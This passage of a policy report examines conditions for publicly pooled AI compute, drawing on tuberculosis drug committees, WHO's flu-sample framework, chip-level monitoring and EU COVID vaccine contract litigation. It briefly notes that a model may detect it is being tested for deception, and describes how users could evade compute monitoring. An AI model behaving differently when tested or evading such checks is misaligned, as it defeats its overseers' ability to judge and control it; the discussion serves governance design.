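Much of the template is solid. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and hand over the documentation. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial change, interview its staff, and publish the conclusions. A supplier that misses the deadline for repairing a defect is in default. If an audit reveals a breach, the supplier also loses its right to a fee for cooperating.

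However, the thresholds are missing. The annex on accuracy contains one line, an instruction for the buyer to describe the required levels. The annex on robustness, safety and cybersecurity lists kinds of attack a system should withstand but leaves the buyer to specify the measures. The European Commission also lets the supplier carry out its own conformity assessment and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

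Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy and security an "empty shell". He expects buyers to fill the annexes by pointing to industry standards or negotiating with the supplier, both of which give the supplier the advantage. Only a few very skilled buyers could write good annexes, and they hardly need the template. He would prefer an independent authority that certifies the standards and decides which purchases may go ahead. Such an authority would have more power than WHO, which approves products but leaves the buying to others.

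The blank annexes are good evidence that a contract alone cannot supply a missing standard, but they don't prove that a pool can't write one. A general template had to leave the level of accuracy open because the right level differs between a tool that sorts job applications and one that reads X-rays. But a model that can attack a power grid is dangerous whichever government paid for the computing time, so a pool could write one annex on dangerous abilities for all its members. If it hired people with the right skills, the pool could also be one of the few skilled buyers Sanchez-Graells has in mind.

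### Filling in Annex B

The invented release clause had a gap of the same kind. It obliged large users to have a model tested with "the tests in Annex B", and Annex B did not exist. Suppose a European start-up wins 10 million H100-hours of free public time. That is about a month's use of the public third of a large gigafactory at its opening size of 40,000 H100-equivalents, or about 12 days' use once the site has expanded to 100,000. It plans to publish the weights of the model it trains. A first draft of the annex might read:

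> The laboratory shall receive the finished model 30 days before release. It shall test whether the model can break into a protected computer network without human help, whether it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its operators. The user may release the model only if it passes all three tests. After any substantial change, the user shall submit the model again.

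The start-up hands over its model on 1 March and keeps improving it while it waits, so by 30 March the laboratory has tested a version that the start-up no longer wants to release. If every improvement counts as substantial, each one restarts the 30 days and the model is never released. If the start-up decides which improvements are substantial, it can do what the maker of the rapid tests did.

The word "passes" is ambiguous in the hacking test, because the result depends on how hard the laboratory works. Suppose the laboratory has 40 hacking tasks, and a model fails if it solves 40% of them (16 tasks) or more. The start-up's model solves 9 with one attempt at each, 15 with ten attempts, and 21 after the laboratory's engineers spend two weeks building better tools for it, so it fails only in the third case. The result also depends on chance. If the 40 tasks stand for all the tasks of this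 kind that the laboratory might have chosen, a score of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 24% to 53%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 360 tasks, and good ones are expensive to make.

The deception test is even weaker, because the model may detect that it is being tested. The pool could require the laboratory to run the test and publish the result, but a pass should not count as permission.

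A better draft would fix the effort and compare the model with something that already exists:

> The user shall give the laboratory the model's file and its hash 30 days before release, and shall allow the laboratory to modify its copy. The laboratory shall run the listed hacking and biology tests, with equal time and tools, on this model and on a reference model that the administrator chooses from those already freely available. If the user's model scores more than 10 percentage points above the reference model on either test, the user may not release it without the administrator's written permission. The released file must match the hash. An altered version needs a new test, which shall take no more than five working days.

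Most of the condition is specific and checkable. It is binding because neither the user nor the operator can waive it and the release clause already includes the penalty. The test is whether the release would make the world noticeably more dangerous than it already is, which does not require anyone to agree on a safe score.

This draft has other weaknesses. The reference model gets stronger whenever anyone publishes a better one, so a single reckless developer elsewhere could raise the limit for every user of the pool. The five-day test of an altered version will be less thorough than the original test. The laboratory tests only for the dangers on its list. A start-up with 10 million hours will usually be well behind the largest companies and often behind the best free models too, in which case the condition delays it by a month and has no other effect.

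A pool could borrow the Expert Review Panel's time limit when the listed laboratories are full. The administrator might let the start-up offer the model through its own servers for three months, since the start-up could switch it off if the tests went badly. The administrator could not allow this for published weights, because the start-up could not withdraw them.

Somebody still has to write the tests, keep them secret from developers and replace them as models improve. The gigafactories' first phase has at least €2 billion of public money, and one per cent of that, €20 million, would pay about 25 specialists €160,000 a year for five years. WHO's programme started because UNICEF needed to know which vaccines to buy, and a compute pool could start its own in the same way. Until it does, the pool can make access conditional on testing but not on safety.

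## Use conditions: what recipients must accept and how use is checked

A test at the end of a project can show what a model can do, but not who used the computers or for what. The third premise of the argument for safety conditions is that a pool can limit what people use its computing power for and see whether they comply. Vaccine pools offer little evidence on this, because a nurse has few ways to misuse a vaccine. Tuberculosis drugs provide better evidence. Careless treatment breeds drug-resistant bacteria, so for about ten years an international committee offered cheap drugs only to programmes that met its standards for using them.

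### How the Green Light Committee worked

Doctors can cure ordinary tuberculosis in six to eight months with a few cheap drugs. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis resists the two strongest of these, isoniazid and rifampicin. Treating it takes up to two years of "second-line" drugs, which are more toxic and which few poor countries could afford in 2000. If patients take these drugs irregularly or in the wrong combination, the surviving bacteria become resistant to them too and can infect other people.

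In 1999 WHO and its partners set up a working group, which persuaded drug companies to lower their prices for well-run projects. A year later the group formed the Green Light Committee to decide which projects qualified. *DOTS-Plus & the Green Light Committee* (2000), WHO's brochure for applicants, explains the procedure. Project managers applied through WHO, and the committee compared each project with published guidelines. It could consult outside experts or visit the site before deciding. Rejected projects received written reasons and could reapply after addressing them. Some companies had already refused to sell second-line drugs to projects without the committee's approval, so a rejected project could not buy those drugs at full price either.

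An applicant first needed a working programme for ordinary tuberculosis, in which health workers watched patients take their drugs, supplies did not run out and clinics recorded the results. It also needed a sound plan for treating drug-resistant cases.

The Green Light Committee's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) describes the system at its height. Nine institutions, including Médecins Sans Frontières and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, each supplied two experts. Members connected to a project took no part in the decision on it. In 2008 the committee received 43 applications, approved 34 and asked the other nine applicants for clarification. Approved projects had 90 days to order their drugs and answer any remaining questions. If they missed that deadline, the committee would consider withdrawing approval.

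Each approval covered a set number of patients, and a project that wanted to treat more had to ask again. The committee's chair could agree quickly if the latest monitoring report recommended it, so treating patients well was the easiest way to get more drugs. A compute pool could copy this by releasing computing hours in instalments.

Monitoring was compulsory, and each site was supposed to be visited once a year. The committee had 69 accredited consultants for this work. In 2008 they visited 35 of the 93 sites approved by the end of that year, though some of the 93 had only recently been approved. The problems they found were mostly weak laboratories, poor management of drug stocks and too few staff. The Global Fund required the committee's review for every grant that paid for second-line drugs, and contributed $50,000 per grant each year to the cost. Programmes with Global Fund money accounted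 for 83% of the patients the committee had approved. As with the Fund's own quality rules, much of the pressure to comply came from the organisation that paid.

### Why the committee lost its veto

By December 2008 the committee had approved treatment for 49,858 patients in 60 countries, but many fewer had received it. Sullivan and Ben Amor (2016), in *Global Introduction of New Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Drugs*, count only 29,000 patients who started treatment through the committee in its first ten years. According to the Stop TB Partnership's *Transition Plan for the New Global Framework* (2011), about 13,000 started in 2010, or about 3% of the estimated 440,000 new cases a year worldwide. TB Online, a website on tuberculosis, described "widespread frustration" with the pace. In February 2010 the organisations involved concluded that their support should "explicitly shift from a controlling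 to a supporting mode".

The committee was only partly to blame. In 2010 it approved 42,033 patients, more than three times as many as started treatment, so refusals cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap was due to delay, because approvals had tripled in a year and programmes needed time to enrol people. The drugs were also still expensive, at between $4,400 and almost $9,000 per patient through the committee's channel in 2011, according to a Médecins Sans Frontières estimate reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Manufacturers had received far fewer orders than the estimates of need suggested and had little reason to seek WHO approval for drugs that expired quickly. Still, the paperwork may have put off some countries from applying at all, and no count of applications would include them.

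At a meeting in February 2011, governments, donors and technical agencies agreed to abolish the application and let any country order directly from the Global Drug Facility, according to the World Health Organization's *Report of the Stakeholder meeting on the way forward* (2011). Buyers would remain accountable for treating patients properly, and the organisers expected them to take part in regular monitoring. The new framework took effect on 1 July 2011. According to the Stop TB Partnership (2012), regional committees were operating in the Americas, Europe and the Western Pacific by early 2012, with a global committee to advise them.

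The transition plan estimated that the system would cost about $23 million a year without the veto, up from $5–6 million, mainly because countries needed much more help with training and planning. Dropping the veto also weakened the condition. Programmes previously needed approval to get drugs through this channel, but under the new rules monitors visit after the drugs have arrived.

### Did the conditions protect the drugs?

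The best evidence comes from Cegielski, Dalton and colleagues, in *Extensive drug resistance acquired during treatment of multidrug-resistant tuberculosis*. They followed 832 patients in nine countries, five of which met the committee's criteria and four of which had not applied. They tested the patients' bacteria every month for new resistance during treatment. Patients at approved sites were about a quarter as likely as those at the other sites to develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which also resists the most important second-line drugs. The estimate stayed much the same after they adjusted for resistance at the start of treatment and for differences between sites.

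The countries volunteered for the study and chose whether to apply to the committee, so the approved ones may already have had better health services. Approval also did not always prevent further drug resistance. Georgia, with the committee's support, was the first low- or middle-income country to offer diagnosis and treatment to everyone with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. Kempker, Kipiani and colleagues (2015) found in *Acquired Drug Resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis and Poor Outcomes* that 19 of 141 patients there developed further resistance during treatment, and in 14 of them the disease became extensively resistant.

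At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, many people with resistant tuberculosis received treatment outside the committee's programme. *Adverse events in the treatment of MDR-TB patients* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reports that Vietnam's national programme did not receive the results for these patients. A strict scheme can improve practice among the people it admits but collect no information about everyone else, and a compute pool runs the same risk.

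### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its member states adopted in 2011, attaches conditions to an input, as a compute pool would, whereas the Green Light Committee controlled the use of a finished product. Laboratories around the world send samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to WHO's network, and companies use them to develop vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 bird flu samples, objecting that companies abroad could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford, and the framework was the eventual compromise.

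A company outside the network must sign a contract with WHO before it receives a sample. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate the percentage within a range of 5–20%. Laboratories that do not make vaccines or antivirals have lighter duties. A recipient may pass the sample on only to someone who has also signed with WHO, and disputes that the parties cannot resolve go to binding arbitration. Companies that use the network also together pay WHO $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs.

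Most of this would transfer well to computing time. The recipient signs a contract with the body that runs the scheme before receiving samples, and accepts duties covering what it later makes. The end user in a pooled purchase usually signs nothing, but a developer could sign a similar contract before its account opens, promising to submit any large model for testing. Under a rule like the one on passing samples along, a cloud company could rent out the pool's computing hours only to clients that had accepted the same terms.

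The framework's largest gap is genetic data. Its contracts cover physical samples, but a company can now build a vaccine virus from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample or signing anything. Developers that start from a published model can avoid the release clause in a similar way. The companies' promises are also untested, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, extends the idea to other pathogens with pandemic potential and covers sequence information as well as samples. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The Assembly left the details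 to an annex for later negotiation, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts it. The annex must settle who has to sign a contract and what triggers the duty, which is harder than agreeing on a percentage.

### What a data-centre operator can see

An AI developer's work is harder to observe than a flu vaccine factory, but the operator of the machines it runs on can learn quite a lot about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. Some are usable now, some are "near-term" and need engineering but no new science, some need research, and some are speculative.

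| What the pool wants to know | How it could find out | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Checks on identity, owners and stated purpose | Near-term | A user can split its work among several clouds |
| How much computing the user has had | Billing records | Usable now | Each operator sees only its own machines |
| What type of work it is | Software that classifies jobs by power use and data traffic | Usable now with cooperative users, near-term with evasive ones | Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work |
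| Which model came out | Verifiable records of the training run | Needs research | Methods for large runs are immature |
| Where the chips are | Timed replies to signals | Near-term in software | Strong protection against tampering needs research |

**Identity.** The idea of customer checks comes from banking. Before renting out a large amount of computing power, the operator establishes the customer's legal identity, real owners, key staff and intended use. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Any one company can easily run these checks. Ansari sees the difficulty in coordination, because a customer that one operator turns away can go to another. The European tender already requires operators to screen users, so a pool there would mainly need to agree on common questions.

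Operators record the type and number of chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. They can use these records to warn a customer who is approaching a threshold. Under the release clause, which has a limit of 7 million H100-equivalent hours, the operator might notify the administrator when a user reached 3.5 million. This would give the developer and the laboratory time to arrange the tests, without anyone having to look at the developer's code or data.

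**Type of work.** Training an AI model produces a distinctive pattern, in which many chips draw high power for a long time and exchange a lot of data. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise such patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 jobs a month would still misjudge about 500, though it could analyse only the largest jobs and check those by hand.

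This accuracy in telling AI apart from other work, such as climate simulation, is less useful in a gigafactory, where nearly all the work will be AI. Suppose two developers each train a language model on 2,000 chips for two months, one on medical records and the other on malicious software. Their power use and data traffic could be almost identical, so an operator cannot rely on outside observation to enforce a ban on building hacking tools. At most, the operator can compare a user's stated purpose with its pattern of use, and question a company that applied to run a small translation service and then trained continuously on thousands of chips.

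Linking a finished model to a particular training run is the hardest step. A hash can show that the file a developer released is the one a laboratory tested, but not that the developer made it with the computing hours being checked. Researchers have proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used at each point. An inspector could then rerun a few short stretches and see whether the results match. Ansari concludes that these methods still need research. Until they work, inspectors could use a cruder check, comparing the hours a developer used with the size of the model it submits.

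The third premise therefore holds for only some conditions. A pool can enforce limits on who uses the machines, how many chips they use at once and how many hours they get. Enforcing limits on what the machines are used for depends largely on what users declare and on tests of the finished model.

### When the pool does not trust the operator

All these checks assume that the operator reports honestly. The operator can lose customers by enforcing the rules, so a pool needs some evidence of its own.

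Inspection is the simplest source and is usable now. An inspector can visit the building, count the chips and read the electricity meter. If the operator's records show 20,000 chips at work and the site draws enough power for 35,000, somebody is using chips that are missing from the records. Ansari cautions that power readings are coarse and that nobody has published error rates for using them to detect AI training. They work better for checking the operator's totals than for identifying a particular job.

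Some newer chips can provide evidence of what software they are running, a method called attestation. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key built in by the manufacturer and starts up only with software that carries a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report on its state, which an outsider can check. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a required safety test, or that its training stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model.

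This protection was designed for much smaller jobs than training a frontier model. Ansari notes that current versions do not cover many chips working together. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Rubin systems would extend it to a rack of 72 chips. At EuroHPC's conversion rate, such a rack equals about 525 H100s and would need a year and a half to reach the threshold of 7 million hours. Reaching it in a month would take about 18 racks, and the developer would have to combine the evidence from all of them.

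A meter built into the chip could count operations independently of the operator. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. A tamper-resistant version might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The European gigafactories will probably buy their first chips well before then.

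Location checks are closer to being ready. A server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within four thousandths of a second means that the chip is at most 600 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Location checks would be most useful to a pool that bought chips outright and wanted to stop members from reselling them, since a pool that buys access time already knows where the chips are.

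### Stopping the hours

Nobody can take back a vaccine once it has been injected. Tuberculosis drugs arrive over many months, so the Green Light Committee could in theory stop supplying a badly run programme. This was its strongest sanction, but it was hardest to use against programmes already treating people, because interrupting treatment could harm patients and breed the drug resistance the committee wanted to prevent.

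Access time is easier to withdraw. Operators already routinely suspend accounts and restrict the use of chips, and Ansari rates this as usable now. Stopping a training run also does less damage than stopping a course of treatment. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume from the last one, and a mistaken suspension wastes some money and time. Stopping a service is more serious. If a hospital runs its records system on the pool's machines, patients may suffer for a breach that had nothing to do with them. A sensible contract would let the operator stop training quickly but give users of a running service time to move.

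An operator that can stop a user's jobs can also impose milder penalties. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to AI the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, members or accountable officials tended to monitor use, and penalties tended to grow with the seriousness of the offence. An operator could start with a warning, then reduce a user's chip allocation, then pause its jobs, and close the account only as a last resort. A pool of governments would probably not behave like a fishing village, since most of its users would never meet, but small penalties are still easier to impose than large ones.

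This leverage shrinks as a project nears its end. A developer with an allowance of 10 million hours that breaks a rule after 9.5 million loses only the last 5%, and by then it may have copied its model elsewhere. The pool could adapt the committee's system of expansions by releasing the allowance in five instalments of 2 million hours, with a short check before each new instalment that the previous one went to the declared project. It could also withhold the final instalment until the developer delivered the model for testing, as long as the developer still needed those hours to finish it.

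### Asking something in return for public compute

A pool that offers free or subsidised hours has a simple reason to set conditions, because the public is paying. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines how governments provide computing power and recommends that they explore "conditionality for user access to compute". The report draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in places including Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States, and on two discussions with outside specialists.

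Their main worry is that governments subsidising commercial computing may end up supporting companies that already dominate the market. Without careful design, the investment could increase the concentration it was meant to reduce. Davies and Vipra present conditions on users as one way to keep more of the value in public hands, along with protecting the policy from industry lobbying and helping a wider range of organisations use the machines. They also want suppliers and users to make environmental commitments.

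This argument supports public-benefit conditions more than safety conditions, but one contract could include both. A government that already asks a start-up to report its energy use or share its results can also require it to submit large models for testing. The recommendation is only to "explore" the policy, which is reasonable given how little experience there is with it. The argument is much weaker for commercial customers, who pay the full price.

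### Privacy, small users and other clouds

Companies and public bodies put valuable secrets on rented machines, such as a hospital's patient records or code that may be a start-up's only asset. Checking who used the machines and for how many hours is fairly easy to defend, because the operator already needs that information for billing. Even hours can reveal a competitor's plans, though, so the administrator should probably receive only names and totals, and only above a threshold. Checking what the machines are used for is more intrusive. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that operators cannot verify the details of a job without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Attestation may eventually avoid this, but until then each extra detail the pool demands reduces its users' privacy.

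The burden on small users depends on where the pool sets the threshold for review. The Green Light Committee reviewed every programme that wanted its drugs. A compute pool can be more selective because very large training runs are necessarily few. A gigafactory with 40,000 H100-equivalents supplies about 350 million hours a year, so at most 50 users a year could each consume 7 million. If governments hold a third of the capacity, at most about 17 could do so on public hours. A university team that needs 5,000 hours could pass an identity check, sign a standard contract and face no further review. But small jobs can also be dangerous. A developer can remove the safeguards from a published model with very little computing, and a threshold based on hours would miss this.

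Users who dislike the conditions can also work elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to foreign providers, informal channels and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. In 2025, for example, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That evidence concerns outright bans, however. Gomes expects more users to stay where auditors can reach them if governments combine monitoring with subsidised access. Free hours in a European gigafactory would be an offer of that kind.

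Subsidies will keep users who value the computing hours more than they mind the conditions. Subsidies will do less to keep a developer with something to hide, who can also split a project among operators so that none of them sees all of it. Small companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. If the pool then records fewer breaches, its administrator will not know whether users are behaving better or the worst of them have left.

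## Enforcement: penalties, liability and secrecy in vaccine contracts

An operator can quickly close the account of a user who breaks the rules, but sometimes the operator itself will break them. The pool must then enforce a contract against a company whose machines its members need. The EU had a similar problem with COVID-19 vaccines. It sued AstraZeneca for delivering too few doses, and Pfizer and BioNTech sued three member states for refusing doses ordered on their behalf. Courts have ruled on claims from both sides, so these contracts are a good test of the fourth premise, that someone penalises breaches heavily enough to make them unprofitable.

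### Who signed, who paid and who carried the risk

The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) describes how the European Commission bought vaccines for the 27 member states. A joint team of Commission officials and representatives of seven countries, including Poland, negotiated the contracts. A steering board with one representative per country oversaw the talks and approved each contract before signature.

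By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers. Eight of the contracts were advance purchase agreements, for which the EU budget had paid more than €2.55 billion up front by the end of that year. The down payment counted towards a vaccine's price if regulators approved it, but the EU might not get all its money back if they did not. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (Rantos, 2026), written to advise the judges of the EU's highest court, notes that the Commission called the scheme an "insurance policy". Taxpayers took on some of the manufacturers' risk, and in return the member states were assured of affordable doses if a vaccine worked.

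Because each country ordered and paid for its own doses, a manufacturer that wanted its money had to claim it from a national government.

Manufacturers made cautious delivery promises because nobody had yet produced these vaccines in bulk. AstraZeneca promised only to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver 300 million doses between December 2020 and June 2021 (Fortune, 2021), a much weaker commitment than a promise to deliver them.

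Under the contracts, a patient harmed by a vaccine could still sue the manufacturer under the EU's normal product liability rules. Manufacturers had pressed for US-style immunity, but the negotiators refused. If the patient won, the country that had given the vaccine would pay the compensation and the manufacturer's legal costs. A manufacturer lost this protection if the harm came from wilful misconduct, gross negligence or a failure to follow EU manufacturing standards. This exception works rather like a safety condition, because a company that neglects quality has to pay for the damage itself.

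The contracts also limited how governments could resell or donate doses, but Poland still sold or gave away some of its surplus. Members of the European Parliament from the Greens/EFA group went to court to see these and other terms.

### What the auditors found

The EU set up its steering board on 18 June 2020, two months after Britain created its vaccine taskforce and a month after the United States announced its programme. The British and American teams included specialists in supply chains and logistics, but the Commission had not considered beforehand which skills its negotiators would need.

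The formal tenders did not change the main terms of the first nine contracts. Negotiators agreed on price, volume and liability with each company before the Commission invited it to bid, usually within about ten days. About 40% of the points were for production capacity, and every company that signed in 2020 received at least half marks on each criterion. The auditors found only a weak link between these marks and the doses that arrived later. If a pool scores bidders on their security plans, those scores could also be only weakly linked to performance, since a good plan is easier to write than to carry out.

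The contracts varied a good deal in what they let the EU do about late deliveries.

| Term | How many contracts had it |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer is expressly not liable for late delivery | 4 of 11 |
| The buyer may terminate the contract or cancel orders after a long delay | 5 of 11 |
| The price per dose falls if delivery is late | 4 of 11, all among the later ones |
| The EU explicitly gets priority if the world runs short | None of the 8 advance purchase agreements |
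| Penalties back a promise to put the EU first from 2022 | 2, both signed in 2021 |

Britain did better at securing priority clauses, which appeared in four of its five contracts, but none of the five had a penalty for late delivery. The American government could rely on a law that puts its orders ahead of everyone else's, and five of its six agreements allowed it to place officials inside the manufacturers' facilities. Priority and on-site access seem to have been more useful than penalties for late delivery.

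The EU's terms improved in 2021, probably in part because regulators had approved several vaccines by then and the buyers had learned from the first shortages.

The auditors could not examine how the largest contract came about. In March 2021 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, conducted the preliminary talks with Pfizer and BioNTech herself. The joint team took no part in that stage, contrary to the Commission's decision on how to buy vaccines. The steering board agreed in April to go ahead, and in May the Commission signed for 900 million doses, with an option on 900 million more. The auditors asked the Commission which experts it had consulted, when the talks took place and what the two sides had agreed, but received none of this information.

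### The EU against AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca warned the Commission in December 2020 that it would miss its first target. By the end of March it had delivered 30 million doses, a quarter of what was due. The contract contained no specific remedy for the shortfall, so the Commission first sent a letter asking for informal talks, as the dispute procedure required, and then went to court in Brussels. According to Fortune, most member states' ambassadors supported a lawsuit, while Germany and France wanted more time to think.

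The EU wanted AstraZeneca to deliver 90 million more doses before July. According to DW, the EU's lawyer told the court that AstraZeneca had given unclear information and that a six-month delay was "obviously a failure". AstraZeneca's lawyer answered that the company had promised only its best reasonable efforts, not the full volume.

On 18 June 2021 the court found that AstraZeneca had intentionally broken the contract. It had given Britain priority by choosing not to supply the EU from factories in Oxford and the Netherlands that it could have used. A vague promise can therefore still be enforceable if the buyer can point to something specific the seller failed to do.

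The remedy was much weaker than the finding. The court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, or at most €500 million. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca and the EU both claim victory in court battle* (2021), AstraZeneca interpreted this as a total of 80.2 million doses since the contract began, of which it had already delivered more than 70 million. On that reading, it had about 10 million doses left to deliver and faced at most €100 million in penalties. It expected to pass the target within days. AstraZeneca also noted that the court had refused to order it to supply the EU from a British factory (Medical Xpress, 2021).

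The two sides settled in September, before the court ruled on the main claim. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver 60 million doses by the end of that month, 75 million by the end of the year and 65 million after that, according to Alliance News' *AstraZeneca and EU reach settlement over vaccine dispute*. The schedule ran until March 2022, nine months after the original deadline. In return, the Commission withdrew all its claims for compensation.

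By then the EU no longer depended on AstraZeneca, because Pfizer had supplied extra doses. The Commission had also stopped ordering AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was probably its most effective penalty. It did not sue Janssen, which also delivered only a third of its promised doses by the end of June but kept the Commission informed about its production problems.

Governments also have powers that don't come from a contract. From January 2021 the EU required manufacturers to get permission before exporting COVID-19 vaccines, and it used this rule to block one shipment. It treated blocking exports as a last resort.

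### Pfizer against Hungary, Poland and Romania

After the winter of 2021–22, demand for vaccines fell sharply, and governments in central and eastern Europe complained that they had too many. In April 2022 Poland announced that it would not accept or pay for its remaining doses. Hungary did the same that November for about 3 million doses, worth around €60 million, citing the war in Ukraine. Romania also refused deliveries.

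Pfizer and BioNTech sued Hungary in Belgium in January 2023. According to The Gaze's *Pfizer Sues Hungary over Non-Payment under Vaccine Supply Contract*, a court refused to fast-track the case that March, and the case then stalled. The companies sued Poland and Romania later that year.

Poland argued that infections had fallen, that the arrival of Ukrainian refugees had strained its budget, and that Pfizer might have abused its market position. Notes from Poland's *Belgian court orders Poland to pay Pfizer €1.3bn for Covid vaccines* (2026) reports that the Brussels court rejected all three arguments on 1 April 2026. The court ordered Poland to take about 64 million doses, which it had decided four years earlier it did not need, and to pay about €1.3 billion, or roughly €20 per dose. It ordered Romania to take its doses and pay €600 million.

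Janusz Cieszyński, a former Polish deputy health minister, complained that countries had to buy all the doses or be "left with nothing". The complaint is fair, since one administrator's contract can bind pool members that would have ordered less. Poland had a seat on the joint team, but the team took no part in the preliminary talks on this contract. Still, Poland was represented on the steering board that approved the tender.

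Pfizer was still not paid after winning in court, so it tried to seize the fees that Eurocontrol, the Brussels-based body that manages European air traffic, passes on to national air-traffic agencies. Those fees provide about 80% of the Polish agency's revenue, and the government had to promise to keep it running. On 12 November the Belgian court lifted the seizure of the Polish agency's fees, according to Notes from Poland's *Belgian court overturns seizure of Polish air-traffic agency's funds* (2026). Poland's health ministry explained that the agency is a separate legal entity and is not liable for the state's debts, in a statement reprinted in Nasz Dziennik's *Nie będzie decyzji o zajęciu środków PAŻP na rzecz koncernu Pfizer* (2026).

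Romania's agency, however, announced eight days later that Eurocontrol had again blocked its funds (Ilie, 2026, *Pfizer a poprit din nou conturile ROMATSA, în litigiul cu statul român*). The Brussels court has set a hearing on the Romanian seizure for 4 January 2027 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romanian air traffic operator ROMATSA gets January 2027 hearing*). Poland has appealed against the April ruling and asked the court to suspend it (Polskie Radio, 2026, *Poland appeals Brussels ruling in Pfizer vaccine dispute*).

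### Why the payment claims were firmer

| Claim | What the claimant had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The EU wants doses on time from AstraZeneca | That the company's efforts fell short of "best reasonable" | A partial order after about two months, then a later timetable and no compensation |
| Pfizer and BioNTech want payment from Poland and Romania | That the countries had ordered the doses and refused them | €1.9 billion awarded after about two and a half years, with Poland's appeal and the attempts to collect continuing |
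| Pfizer and BioNTech want payment from Hungary | The same | No fast-track ruling, and the case stalled |

The sellers' claims were easier to prove than the buyers'. The amount owed on an unpaid order is the number of doses multiplied by the price, so the only remaining question is whether the buyer has an excuse for not paying. To show that a manufacturer's efforts were inadequate, a buyer has to know what its factories could have produced, and the manufacturer holds that information.

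Delay also favoured the sellers. Pfizer and BioNTech claimed interest, so waiting cost them relatively little. The buyers got a court order much faster, but they also needed it much more urgently, because a vaccine dose that arrives nine months late has lost much of its value. The Commission therefore had a strong reason to give up its claim for compensation in exchange for a firm delivery date.

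Sellers do not always have the stronger claim. If the Commission had signed a contract with a fixed sum for every late dose, it would have had a claim much like Pfizer's. It did obtain price reductions for lateness in some of the later contracts. Safety duties can take the same form. If a contract requires the operator to pay €2 million for each quarter in which an inspector finds an unguarded server room, the pool has a claim like Pfizer's. A duty to "make reasonable efforts to protect stored models" would instead put the pool in the position the Commission was in against AstraZeneca.

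### Contracts that the public could not read

In January 2021 several members of the European Parliament asked the Commission for the vaccine contracts. Lawyers acting for 86,000 petitioners made a separate request. The Commission released versions with the prices, the terms on compensating manufacturers and the negotiators' names blacked out. Much of this secrecy was pointless, since the prices and the full contracts with AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna had leaked by April 2021.

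On 17 July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had withheld too much information about its vaccine contracts, including the compensation clauses and the names on the negotiators' declarations that they had no conflicts of interest. The Commission had argued that disclosing too much could expose it to claims for damages under the contracts, Euronews (2024) reported. The sellers had therefore obtained a binding condition of their own, confidentiality, which the buyer took seriously.

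The Commission appealed, and in June 2026 Rantos advised the Court of Justice to reject the appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Commission did not grant the public sufficiently broad access to agreements*, 2026). He argued that publishing the compensation clauses would not provoke more lawsuits, because those clauses only settle who reimburses whom and do not change what an injured patient can claim. He also argued that nobody can check whether negotiators were impartial without knowing who they were. His opinion does not bind the judges, who then began to deliberate.

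A second case concerned text messages that von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, exchanged during the preliminary talks. The *New York Times* had asked for them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in January 2022 that the Commission had handled a request for the messages badly. In May 2025 the General Court rejected the Commission's refusal to release them (McNeil, 2025, *Court rejects European Commission's refusal to share texts*). A motion of no confidence in von der Leyen's Commission failed that July.

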